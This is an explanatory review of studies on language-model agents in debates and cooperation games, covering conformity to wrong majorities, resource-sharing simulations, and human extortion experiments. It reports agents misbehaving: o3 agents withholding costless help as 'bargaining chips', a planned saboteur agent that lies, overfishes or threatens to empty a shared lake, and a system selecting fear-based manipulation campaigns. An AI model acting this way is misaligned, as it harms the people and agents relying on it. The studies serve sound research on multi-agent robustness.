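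In 1965, the psychologist Richard Willis separated independence, which means judging each claim on its merits, from anticonformity, which means refusing to change position. An experiment in which the group is always wrong cannot distinguish the two, and earlier tests of these methods did not include groups that were right.

Anchored reconsideration was meant to produce independence, but on MMLU it raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7. Hussain and Nielbo explain that the model cannot tell whether a confident group is right or wrong. It can only weigh the group's answer against its own, so an instruction that makes it favour its own answer does so in either case.

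The explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that the test made the trade-off hard to avoid. Colleagues in a real team can give reasons, show calculations or point to a source. Each line is also based on only six averages, with one wording for each method, although the slope was negative for nearly every individual model. Balanced training improved both qualities in the two Llama models, so the frontier seems to limit what a short instruction can do rather than what a model can learn. However, the two experiments are not directly comparable, because the balanced models were trained and given the mixed test on trivia conversations.

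### What moves an agent off the frontier

Reasoning raised both resistance and receptivity on MMLU, by 2.6 and 2.2 points, but neither change was statistically significant. Hussain and Nielbo divided the 57 MMLU subjects into 20 whose answers a model can usually work out, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that depend mostly on memory. Reasoning raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5% in the first group, but changed neither measurably in the second. It did not raise both on SimpleQA, where there is little to work out, or on GPQA, where these models rarely complete a correct derivation.

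They chose this division after seeing the overall pattern, so it needs confirmation on new questions. A person who knew only the written criterion sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, which shows the criterion is clear but not that the result will hold elsewhere.

The gain in receptivity may also come mostly from the models' own reasoning. A model that got a question wrong when it had to answer at once might get it right after working through it, whatever the other assistants said. The experiment has no condition in which the models reason step by step without seeing other answers, so it cannot separate better reasoning from better use of advice. This difference matters for the claim that reasoning makes agents better at accepting correction, though it may not matter to an owner who wants right answers.

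Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a fact or running a calculation would help more, because the check would not depend on the model's own derivation, but they did not test this. Another assistant can also supply useful information. Four wrong assistants overturned 22.8% of right answers on MMLU, but when one of the four gave the right answer, the other three overturned 15.3%. The devil's advocate, which only added another wrong answer, had no reliable effect on resistance.

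### Controlling who reads whose answer

Another approach changes what the agents read without changing the agents themselves. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate method called DEAR. After each round, software measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. One controller uses these similarities to decide whose answers each agent will read next, and another adjusts the randomness of each agent's output. Both controllers are trained on whether the group's final answer is right.

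The experimenters compared DEAR with ordinary debate, using three copies of Qwen3-8B with different reasoning styles. They counted how often an agent switched from a right answer to the majority's wrong one, and how often an agent switched from a wrong answer to the majority's right one.

| Question set | Right answers lost, ordinary debate | Right answers lost, DEAR | Wrong answers corrected, ordinary debate | Wrong answers corrected, DEAR |
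|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.3% | 12.5% | 65.2% | 84.2% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 51.4% | 18.3% | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| ARC-C (school science) | 22.5% | 14.2% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 41.7% | 18.3% | 79.3% | 86.7% |

DEAR did better on both counts in all four sets. In one physics problem, two agents concluded that a diagram had six loops, while the third correctly answered three. The controller let the first two agents read the third agent's answer but stopped the third from reading theirs. One of the two changed its answer in the next round, and the other did so in the round after that.

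These gains are consistent with the frontier because DEAR adds information that a short instruction lacks. Its controllers had learned from questions with known answers which patterns of agreement tend to precede a right result. The protection comes from how the system routes messages. An agent that never reads a wrong majority's answer doesn't have to resist it, so the gains don't show that any agent became more robust, and the protection could disappear if the same agent joined another team.

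The percentages for GSM8K may rest on few cases. Ordinary debate answered 93.5% of a 400-question sample correctly, so an agent with the right answer probably rarely faced a wrong majority. The measure also counts an agent as corrected by the majority when it reaches the majority's answer by rethinking the problem on its own, even if it never read that answer.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

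Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often agents change their answers without influence from others. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy reconsidered its original answer under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

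The agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw the others' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. Of the changes made after seeing the others' answers, 55% came from agents that had also changed when they reconsidered alone, though not always to the same answer. Without the solo condition, an experimenter might have attributed all of these changes to conformity.

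Agents did conform to one another. In 29.3% of cases where they had kept their answer when reconsidering alone, they switched to another agent's answer after seeing it. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

Models vary widely in how often they spontaneously change their answers. On the same kind of question, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The wording of the prompt also affects the rate. In a separate test on GPQA, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

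Hussain and Nielbo did not include such a control, but spontaneous change is unlikely to explain most of the cases in which their models abandoned a right answer. On the multiple-choice sets, 84–89% of these switches were to the answer the group had named, compared with the third expected if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. Their receptivity figures are harder to interpret, because a model that corrects itself ends up with the same answer as one that accepts a correction.

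### Reasons can mislead too

False explanations can convince an agent, although explanations might also help it judge answers better than bare assertions do. Hao and colleagues started agents with a right answer, then showed them a wrong answer from one other agent, either alone or with a plausible false explanation. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time without the explanation and 87.0% of the time with it. The rate rose from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. The researchers had selected cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so these rates overstate how often agents would be misled in ordinary debates.

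The experimenters also tested a defence in which they used a statistical model to predict which agents were likely to adopt another agent's answer, then told the top fifth to be more independent. Among these agents, harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. The model could identify agents that were likely to change their answers, but it was much worse at predicting whether the change would be harmful.

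The result was different when the experimenters used the answer key to select agents that had started with the right answer and kept it when reconsidering alone. Among the 20% of these agents most at risk, telling them to be independent cut harmful changes by 13.6 points and raised accuracy by 14.6. These agents had no initial mistakes for their colleagues to correct. An owner without an answer key cannot select agents this way, the same obstacle that Hussain and Nielbo found.

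### Debate compared with self-correction

Debate uses more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than independent work, because every agent has to read what the others write. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, a majority vote on the agents' first answers was right on 76.2% of all 4,900 questions. The vote's accuracy rose to 77.35% whether agents reconsidered alone or after reading one another's answers and reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the others' work corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57% more tokens. Individual agents became about 4 points more accurate on the disputed questions, but this did not improve the group's decision.

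In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) made a similar comparison with teams of ten copies of a small model. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and shortened reasoning, then revised its own answer, and repeated this once. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone would affect them. The team's answer was the most common one after the last round.

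| Questions | Model | One agent, first answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Science, logic and accounting | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Science, logic and accounting | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
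| Science, logic and accounting | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six comparisons, and debate used 2.1–3.4 times as many tokens. Debate was significantly worse than the best alternative for Qwen and Ministral, but the differences for Llama could be due to chance. The self-correcting agents still voted in teams of ten, so the results are evidence against having agents communicate but not against using several agents.

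These were small models with identical training and no assigned roles, so they had little to learn from one another. Wu and colleagues likewise found that ordinary debate did about as well as a simple vote on mathematics (65.3% against 65.2%) and worse on other questions (65.5% against 68.2%). With DEAR, the same model scored 72.3% and 73.7%, so communication may help when it is well controlled. They did not compare DEAR with agents that revise their answers on their own.

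The balanced-training experiment also lacked a condition in which the models reconsidered their answers alone. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that both models in each pair became more accurate on commonsense questions after talking, but some of that improvement might have occurred without a partner.

### Blaming resistance or conformity for a group's error

A wrong answer at the end of a debate does not show whether the agents were too stubborn or too easily led. Counting the wrong answers that agents keep can also be misleading. Hao and colleagues report 1,811 cases in which an agent had a wrong answer and kept it when reconsidering alone. In 891 of these, none of the other four agents had the right answer either, so being more receptive to them would not have corrected the error.

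In the remaining 920 cases, at least one other agent had the right answer. After seeing the others' answers, the agents that had been wrong corrected themselves in 349 cases and stayed wrong in 571. Agents that had been right, and had stayed right when alone, switched to another agent's wrong answer in 295 cases. Missed corrections were therefore almost twice as common as harmful conformity.

Resistance does not explain all 571 missed corrections, because some of these agents adopted another agent's answer that was also wrong. The agents saw only which option each of the others had chosen, and the right answer often had little support. When the experimenters controlled the answers of the four other agents, accuracy was 14.0% if one of them was right, 61.2% if two were and 89.2% if three were. The agents seem to have relied heavily on how many others agreed, which helps or harms accuracy depending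 on whether the majority is right.

A team can also fail when it combines individual answers into a group answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna measure this with the oracle gap, the difference between how often at least one agent has the right answer and how often the team chooses it. For Ministral on mathematics, at least one agent was right on 53.0% of problems, but the team was right on only 20.7%. The measure is less informative for multiple-choice questions. Ten agents guessing at random among four options would include the right one 94% of the time, so a large gap there does not necessarily mean that the team discarded real knowledge.

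Ministral's mathematics results also show that agents can lose right answers for reasons other than conformity. After reading the other agents' work, agents abandoned 70% of their right answers, but they adopted the most common answer only 26.5% of the time, and they agreed with each other less than under self-correction (42.3% against 55.2%). Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the additional text disrupted the agents' own reasoning. Giving the agents less to read might therefore have helped, while telling them to resist the majority would probably have done little.

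## Simulations of language models sharing resources and coordinating

In a debate, each agent only has to answer a question. Agents that work together over time also have to pass on information, leave enough of a shared resource for later, and rely on others to do their part. Researchers simulate these situations with groups of language models, with and without a member that works against the rest.

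### Withholding help that costs nothing

Yadav and colleagues designed a game in which no agent gains by refusing to help, but groups of o3 earned only 17% of the possible revenue. Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds and start with different shares of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks, each needing four particular pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. In its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. A sender keeps its own copy and earns money only from the tasks it submits, so sending a piece neither costs nor earns it money.

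The best plan is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A simple program that follows this plan completes about 204 tasks.

The experimenters automated one half of the exchange at a time to distinguish agents that were unwilling to help from agents that were unable to. With automatic requests, software asks for every missing piece, and the agents decide what to send and when to submit. A poor result suggests they are withholding help. With automatic sending, software answers every request truthfully, so a poor result suggests the agents cannot organise their own work. The table gives the tasks completed as a share of the simple program's total.

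| Model | Nothing automated | Automatic requests | Automatic sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The o3 agents could do the work, since they completed 95% of it when software sent the pieces for them. When they had to send the pieces themselves, they completed 15%, even though software made all the requests. The Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, by contrast, shared readily but were poor at asking for what they needed.

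The agents' private notes support this reading of o3. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 notes for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first, and found them in 39.3% of o3's notes but in none from Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Senders in this game lose nothing by sharing, so they have nothing to protect by holding information back until a partner offers a fair exchange, though this is a sensible precaution when a partner might take something of value and give nothing in return.

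The evidence that o3-mini withholds help is weaker. Such phrases appeared in only 0.1% of its notes, and its agents answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated. When requests were automated, their output fell from 50% to 17%, although they had less to do. They also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had all the pieces, down from 95%. The number of automatic messages may have overwhelmed them, so this test may not measure willingness alone.

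Yadav and colleagues also found almost no correlation between cooperation and general ability, measured by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers. The test included only eight models, all from 2025, so it could easily have missed a real relationship.

### What rules, payments and privacy changed

The experimenters tried three simple remedies. The first was a protocol that told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks at once. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece, a tenth of a task's value. The third hid from each agent the others' revenue, public notices and its own earlier notes. The next table uses the same scale as the last.

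| Model | No remedy | Protocol | Payment for sending | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |

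The payment nearly tripled o3's output, which fits the view that its agents had been unwilling to share. Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that lack competence, while payments help models that are unwilling to cooperate. GPT-5 mini does not fit this division. The automation test classed it as unwilling, but the protocol helped it more than the payment did. This may be because the protocol also told agents to send what others requested, so it addressed unwillingness as well as lack of competence.

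The payment also seems to have done more than increase o3's willingness to cooperate. The share of requests its agents answered rose only from 60% to 69%, while the share of completed tasks they submitted rose from 45% to 77%.

Hiding information helped several of the weaker groups, perhaps by making agents less inclined to compete. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse without the public information, possibly because its agents had used it to coordinate, but the confidence intervals overlap. The experimenters did not measure whether any of the remedies made the agents easier or harder to manipulate.

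Doubling the group to 20 agents doubled the available work, but not every model completed more tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output rose from 161 tasks to 293, while DeepSeek-R1's stayed at a little over 80.

### Larger groups and selfish instructions

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied much larger groups in which individual and shared interests conflict. They asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. Half of the requests called for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. The programs then played 20 rounds in groups of up to 256. Their only input was the number of players who had cooperated in each earlier round, and they could not exchange messages, so no player could persuade another.

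They played three games:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 point or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players.
- In the collective-risk game, each player again keeps or contributes 1 point. If at least half contribute, the group avoids a disaster and everyone receives 2 points.
- In the common-pool game, each player harvests a shared resource at a low or a high rate. If everyone harvests at the low rate, the resource renews itself. If everyone chooses the high rate in the same round, it is gone for good.

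The experimenters scored each group's total payoff from 0% to 100% of the possible range. As the share of selfish programs rose, all three models' groups eventually did worse, but at different points. In the public goods game, Claude and GPT groups' payoffs collapsed when the collective share fell to around 40%, while Gemini groups did well even when every program was selfish. Gemini's advantage did not extend to large groups in the common-pool game, where 64 programs scored only about 50% even when all had the collective attitude.

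Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who sometimes copied the model and attitude of a user with a higher payoff. The table shows where the population settled after 2,000 rounds of copying.

| Game | Score, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 4 | Score, groups of 64 | Collective share, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
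| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

They suggest that small groups do better because some of them happen to consist entirely of collective programs. These groups earn so much that other users copy them. A group of 64 is very unlikely to be so uniform.

In the public goods game, larger groups also increase the incentive to be selfish. A player who contributes 1 point gets back half a point in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The player's net loss therefore nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.97 points, even though everyone still gets 2 points instead of 1 if all contribute. The simulation does not separate this effect from the effect of group size on who meets whom.

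### When everyone contributes too much

The collective-risk game is unusual because universal cooperation is wasteful. A group of 64 avoids the disaster once 32 players contribute. If exactly 32 contribute, each contributor gets 2 points per round and everyone else gets 3, for a group total of 160. If all 64 contribute, the total is 128, or 75% on the experimenters' scale.

The group does worst when it falls just short of the number of contributors needed to prevent the disaster. If 31 players contribute, they lose their points and the disaster still happens, so the group's total is 33. If nobody contributes, the total is 64, which corresponds to a score of 24%. The collective programs of the evolved groups of 64 scored 23%, about the same as if nobody had contributed.

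The collective programs tended to contribute too readily. In tests against every possible history of a short game with four players, GPT's programs contributed 91% of the time, Claude's 79% and Gemini's 70%. Groups therefore did best when only about half of their members were collective programs.

Over-cooperation also helps selfish programs spread. When everyone contributes, a player who stops earns 3 points instead of 2 and does no immediate harm, since the group still has more contributors than it needs. Other users then copy that player until too few contributors remain. A program that contributed only when the group was close to the threshold would waste less and give free-riders less to gain. But players who can see only past totals and cannot talk cannot easily decide who should contribute.

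### One greedy member at a shared lake

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds conversation to a common-pool problem. In its best-known version, agents fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses its catch, and then the agents see all the catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

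Piatti and colleagues concluded that only the largest models could keep the lake's fish stock from collapsing, and that asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same made groups last longer. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated some of the experiments with three runs per condition. Large models succeeded with or without this prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues also mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o mini and found that strong models could lead weaker ones to behave more like them. A weak agent that ignored the other agents would not have benefited in this way.

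In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) used groups of four agents and made one uncooperative. Another language model wrote several plans for this agent, chose the most effective, and revised it after each turn. The next table shows averages over six kinds of uncooperative behaviour.

| Model | Cooperative groups lasting 12 rounds | Average rounds survived | Groups with one uncooperative agent lasting 12 rounds | Average rounds survived |
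|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 12.0 | 20% | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 12.0 | 0% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 80% | 10.0 | 0% | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 6.7 | 20% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 20% | 8.0 | 0% | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues report that uncooperative behaviour could cause groups to collapse within one to seven rounds, while cooperative groups survived all 12. The claim about cooperative groups holds only for the two GPT models. The Mistral 7B groups collapsed after one round even when every agent was supposed to cooperate, so an uncooperative agent made no difference to how long they lasted.

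One greedy agent can empty the lake even if the others keep cooperating. The cooperative GPT agents each caught 10 tons a month. If one agent takes 25 tons instead and the other three still take 10, the lake starts the first four months with 100, 90, 70 and 30 tons, and is empty by the end of the fourth. The greedy agent catches at most 100 tons in total, less than the 120 it would have caught over 12 months of cooperation.

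The other three could save the lake by cutting their catches to about 8.3 tons a month each, which would bring the total catch to 50 tons and let the lake refill every month. Each of them would end the year with 100 tons, far more than if the lake collapsed, but the greedy agent would get 300. As with extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, yielding protects the group's total and rewards the agent that caused the problem. In one of the six behaviours, the agent makes this bargain explicit by announcing that it will catch 25 tons a month and will empty the lake if anyone objects.

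Resistance can also destroy the lake. Another behaviour is punishment, in which the agent cooperates until someone exceeds a limit and then overfishes in response. In one generated plan, the limit was 8 tons, and after a single violation the agent took 40 tons a month for the rest of the run. Overfishing hurts everyone who depends on the lake, whereas retaliation in a two-player game hurts only the offender. Even so, groups with a punisher lasted longest on average, because the punishment began only after a violation. Groups collapsed fastest with agents that were openly greedy or rushed to take fish first, and more slowly with agents that lied about their intentions.

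Kulshreshtha and colleagues found that planning made the saboteur more dangerous, but they did not test any defence. A composite score for the health of the group was 51% with a single unrefined plan and 16% when the planning model also checked, ranked and revised its plans. Tests with a crude saboteur may therefore overstate how well a group can cope.

### People and language models after a shock

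*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* compares people with GPT-4 agents in a similar game. Players pick apples from six trees. The apples regrow, but a tree disappears if someone takes its last apple. A program that harvests without restraint is present throughout, and the experimenters randomly remove some of the remaining apples one to three times per game. The resilience score combines the number of apples, the number of trees, how equally players share the harvest, and how often they find food. A score of 1 matches a common baseline without shocks.

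Human groups scored higher than GPT-4 groups across the range of shocks, whether or not they could talk. Without communication, the GPT-4 groups did much worse as shocks became more frequent and severe. Sending messages helped them, but they still did poorly when shocks were both frequent and severe. The experimenters suggest that people left the last apples on a tree while GPT-4 agents tended to take them.

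Only people played a version of the game that was four times as long with slower regrowth, because GPT-4 groups had used up all the apples even in the shorter game. People finished the longer version with about 60% of the trees still standing. When they could talk, every resilience score was at least 0.79.

The equality part of the score may penalise groups for defending themselves. Equality fell slightly when players could communicate, and the experimenters suggest this was because the players kept the greedy program away from the trees. A group that excludes an exploiter to protect a resource is discriminating between partners, but it will score as less equal if the measure includes the exploiter's share.

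The comparison provides little evidence about current models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its agents read text descriptions of a map that people could see on a screen. All groups were also scored against the same baseline, so a group would lose points for managing its trees badly even without shocks. The gap therefore reflects ordinary resource management as well as recovery.

### Retreating when reports become unreliable

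In a stag hunt, a group can fail because members stop trusting one another, even if they would all prefer to cooperate. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tests this with seven language models. In the main version, five copies of a model play up to four rounds, speaking in turn, and the hunt succeeds if at least three choose stag. Each stag hunter gets 4 if the hunt succeeds and 0 if it fails, while each hare hunter always gets 2.

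The experimenters made some agents "corrupted" without telling anyone. These agents chose normally, but software reversed their choice and had the same model write a reason for the reversed choice. The other agents saw only this false report, and the reversed choice counted in the game. Corruption can therefore make a hunt fail because honest agents lose confidence and switch to hare, or because the software changes too many stag choices to hare.

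The second effect is purely mechanical. If all five agents choose stag and the software reverses two choices, three hunters remain and the hunt succeeds. If it reverses three, only two remain and the hunt fails, even though every agent chose to cooperate.

Liu and colleagues recorded the agents' choices before any were reversed, to separate the effect of the reversals from changes in the choices themselves. When one agent in five was corrupted, the original choices included enough stag hunters in 97.2% of cases, and the same share of hunts succeeded. When four in five were corrupted, the original choices would have been enough in 77.8% of cases, but only 12.3% of hunts succeeded. Most of the drop in success therefore came from the reversals, and a smaller part came from honest agents becoming less willing to hunt stag.

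The loss in payoffs can be divided similarly. With four corrupted agents, honest agents earned 1.44 on average, but would have earned 3.03 if the software had carried out everyone's original choices. The reversals do not directly explain the remaining shortfall of 0.97 from the maximum of 4. Some of that shortfall may not be a response to corruption, because some models also made imperfect choices in smaller groups where every agent was honest.

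By this measure, the honest agents were not cautious enough. They would have earned 2 by always hunting hare, more than they earned with three corrupted agents (1.70) or four. Continuing to choose stag looks like loyalty to the group, and it lowered their payoff when the software was reversing most of the other agents' actions. The agents had little chance to work this out in so few rounds, and their instructions told them to help the group reach the best equilibrium.

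Their retreat was broadly consistent with maximizing expected payoff. Suppose an agent thinks each of the other four will hunt stag with probability *q*. Stag has a higher expected payoff than hare only if the chance that at least two of them hunt stag is above one half, which requires *q* to be above about 0.39. Liu and colleagues estimated *q* from the public reports in three ways, and the resulting rules matched 83–85% of honest agents' choices.

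They do not claim that corrupted reports caused the retreat. They had no five-agent groups without corruption for comparison, and reversing a choice changed both what others read and what happened in the game. The statistical results also depend on the controls used. Agents with more past exposure to corruption were less likely to choose stag, but they were more likely to choose it once the analysis controlled for the share of earlier public reports of stag choices. A clearer test would falsify the reports but carry out the agents' original choices.

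In a smaller comparison of error types, replacing corrupted agents' choices with random ones instead of reversing them raised the success rate from 61% to 82% in the first round but made no difference by the third.

### Resistance to advice and the quality of the outcome

An agent may resist pressure in one direction but yield to it in the other. *Beyond Vibe Decision Theory* (2025), an exploratory study, tested how agents respond when explicit advice conflicts with a game's framing. The level of cooperation shifted by up to 34% when competitively framed games came with cooperative advice, but by at most 2% when cooperatively framed games came with competitive advice.

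These models would appear highly robust in a test that used only competitive advice, even though cooperative advice could easily sway them. The asymmetry might reflect a general preference for cooperation. De Curtò and de Zarzà cite earlier work by Akata and colleagues documenting such a bias in language models playing repeated games.

Whether yielding to cooperative advice is a weakness depends on what the other players do. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, two defectors who both accept such advice each go from 1 point to 3. If only one accepts it, that player falls from 1 to 0 while the other rises to 5. An opponent could therefore manipulate an agent by appealing to it to cooperate. We can't tell from the size of the shift in an agent's behavior alone whether it followed good advice or was manipulated.

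Resisting competitive advice was not necessary for a good outcome, and it did not guarantee one either. It protects a group whose members are all willing to cooperate, but in the corrupted stag hunt, an agent that rejected a warning to hunt hare would have lost money. In the fishing game, an agent that refused to overfish would still lose its livelihood if one other agent emptied the lake. The programs in the large-group simulations could not be persuaded at all, yet most groups of 64 ended up close to the worst outcomes.

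### Cooperation produced by manipulation

Susceptible agents can also make a group appear more cooperative. In the simulation by de Curtò and de Zarzà, fear campaigns produced the highest cooperation rate and the lowest autonomy score.

That simulation represents its agents with equations rather than language models. An agent with the average starting inclination to cooperate and no exposure to influence has a 65% probability of cooperating. The system repeats its campaigns every ten steps, and exposure fades between them, so some of the additional cooperation depends on the campaigns continuing.

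The language model, Llama 3.3 70B, proposed campaigns that consistently made moral appeals with factual claims. The experimenters added other candidates, most of them designed to break the rules, and a selection program chose among all the candidates. With no limits, the program chose a fear campaign all ten times and always aimed it at the agents with the most connections. Because the language model did not write the fear messages, this result is a warning about the selection criterion and is not evidence that the model preferred to manipulate.

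Simple rules that barred the program from using fear, exaggeration, misleading claims or very intense campaigns removed much of the pressure. With these rules, cooperation fell from 0.873 to 0.802 and autonomy rose from 0.867 to 0.960. The full system also favoured gentler campaigns and reduced agents' exposure, which gave the cooperation score of 0.770 and autonomy score of 0.985 reported earlier.

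De Curtò and de Zarzà rank these systems by multiplying cooperation, autonomy, integrity (how little the influence distorts what agents believe) and fairness between well-connected and poorly connected agents. The full system scores 0.741, the simple rules 0.733 and the unlimited system 0.645. The order depends on the weight given to each quality. Squaring the cooperation rate would give the full and unlimited systems almost the same score, at 0.571 and 0.563. The full system's small advantage over the simple rules was not statistically significant in repeated simulations with five random seeds.

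De Curtò and de Zarzà also varied how susceptible the agents were. Under the full system, the combined score stayed between 0.737 and 0.745 as average susceptibility rose from 0.25 to 0.85. The agents received so little pressure under these rules that their susceptibility to it hardly mattered. They report that the full system still ranked first and the unlimited one last at every susceptibility tested, but they give the range of scores only for the full system. With unlimited campaigns, exposure was about nine times as high, so differences in susceptibility would probably have mattered more.

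## Evidence from human players and deployed systems

In theory, extortion works on a partner who cares only about their own score. People may also care about fairness, or hope that refusing an unfair deal will get them a better one. Two laboratory experiments tested whether people give in to extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and their results differ on whether extortion benefits the player who uses it.

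### When people refuse to yield

Hilbe and colleagues had 60 students at two German universities each play 60 rounds against a computer program. They did not tell the students that the opponent was a program or how long the game would last. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier examples, and each point was worth €0.10.

Two of the four programs were extortioners, a strong one with an extortion factor of 3 and a mild one with a factor of 1.5. The two generous programs tied the scores together in the same proportions but accepted the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. To earn as much as possible, a student should have cooperated in every round with all four. The last column shows what each program would earn against such a student in a long game.

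| Program | Students | Program's average payoff per round | Payoff against full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | €0.192 | €0.373 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | €0.208 | €0.331 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.235 | €0.300 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.237 | €0.300 |

The extortioners earned more than their human partners but less than the generous programs. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortioners and 67.7% against generous programs. Cooperation with generous programs rose from 53.0% in the first ten rounds to 76.0% in the last ten. With extortioners it went from 30.3% to 39.7%, an increase that could be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortioners never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs.

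The students' refusal to cooperate fully reduced both sides' earnings and made extortion less profitable than generosity. Students' total earnings work out at about €0.13 a round against the strong extortioner, when full cooperation would have earned them €0.19. Each pair earned about €0.32 a round, compared with €0.56 if the student had cooperated fully and €0.52 in the pairs with the strong generous program.

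More than half of the participants said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that slow learning explains the difference, because the extortionate and generous programs were equally complex and offered similar rewards for cooperation.

However, the rewards of cooperating were harder to discover with the strong extortioner than with the strong generous program. After mutual defection, the extortioner always defected again. A student who cooperated at that point got nothing, and the program then cooperated in the next round only 54% of the time. The generous program cooperated 36% of the time after mutual defection, and always cooperated after a student had cooperated alone. Students cooperated 81.1% of the time after their partner had cooperated, but only 22.0% of the time after it had defected. Simple reciprocity could therefore have produced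 some of the refusals, even among students who had not noticed that the terms were unfair.

### Longer games and known machines

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested the strong extortioner and the strong generous program on 256 students in China. They used the same payoffs, counted in points, and divided the students into eight groups of 32. Half of the groups played about 60 rounds and half about 500. Half knew they were playing a fixed computer program, while the others knew only that they had a fixed opponent.

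| Length of game | Students knew they faced a program | Which program earned more |
|---|---|---|
| About 60 rounds | No | Generous |
| About 60 rounds | Yes | No significant difference |
| About 500 rounds | No | Generous |
| About 500 rounds | Yes | Extortionate (2.94 against 2.26) |

The 60-round game with an unidentified opponent reproduced the earlier German result. The extortionate program outscored the generous one only when the game was long and the students knew they faced a program. In that condition, they cooperated with the extortioner in 56.3% of the first 100 rounds and 75.7% of the last 100. Their overall cooperation rate was 68.4% with the extortioner and 64.5% with the generous program, a difference that could be due to chance. Half of the extortioners averaged more than the 3 points per round available from mutual cooperation.

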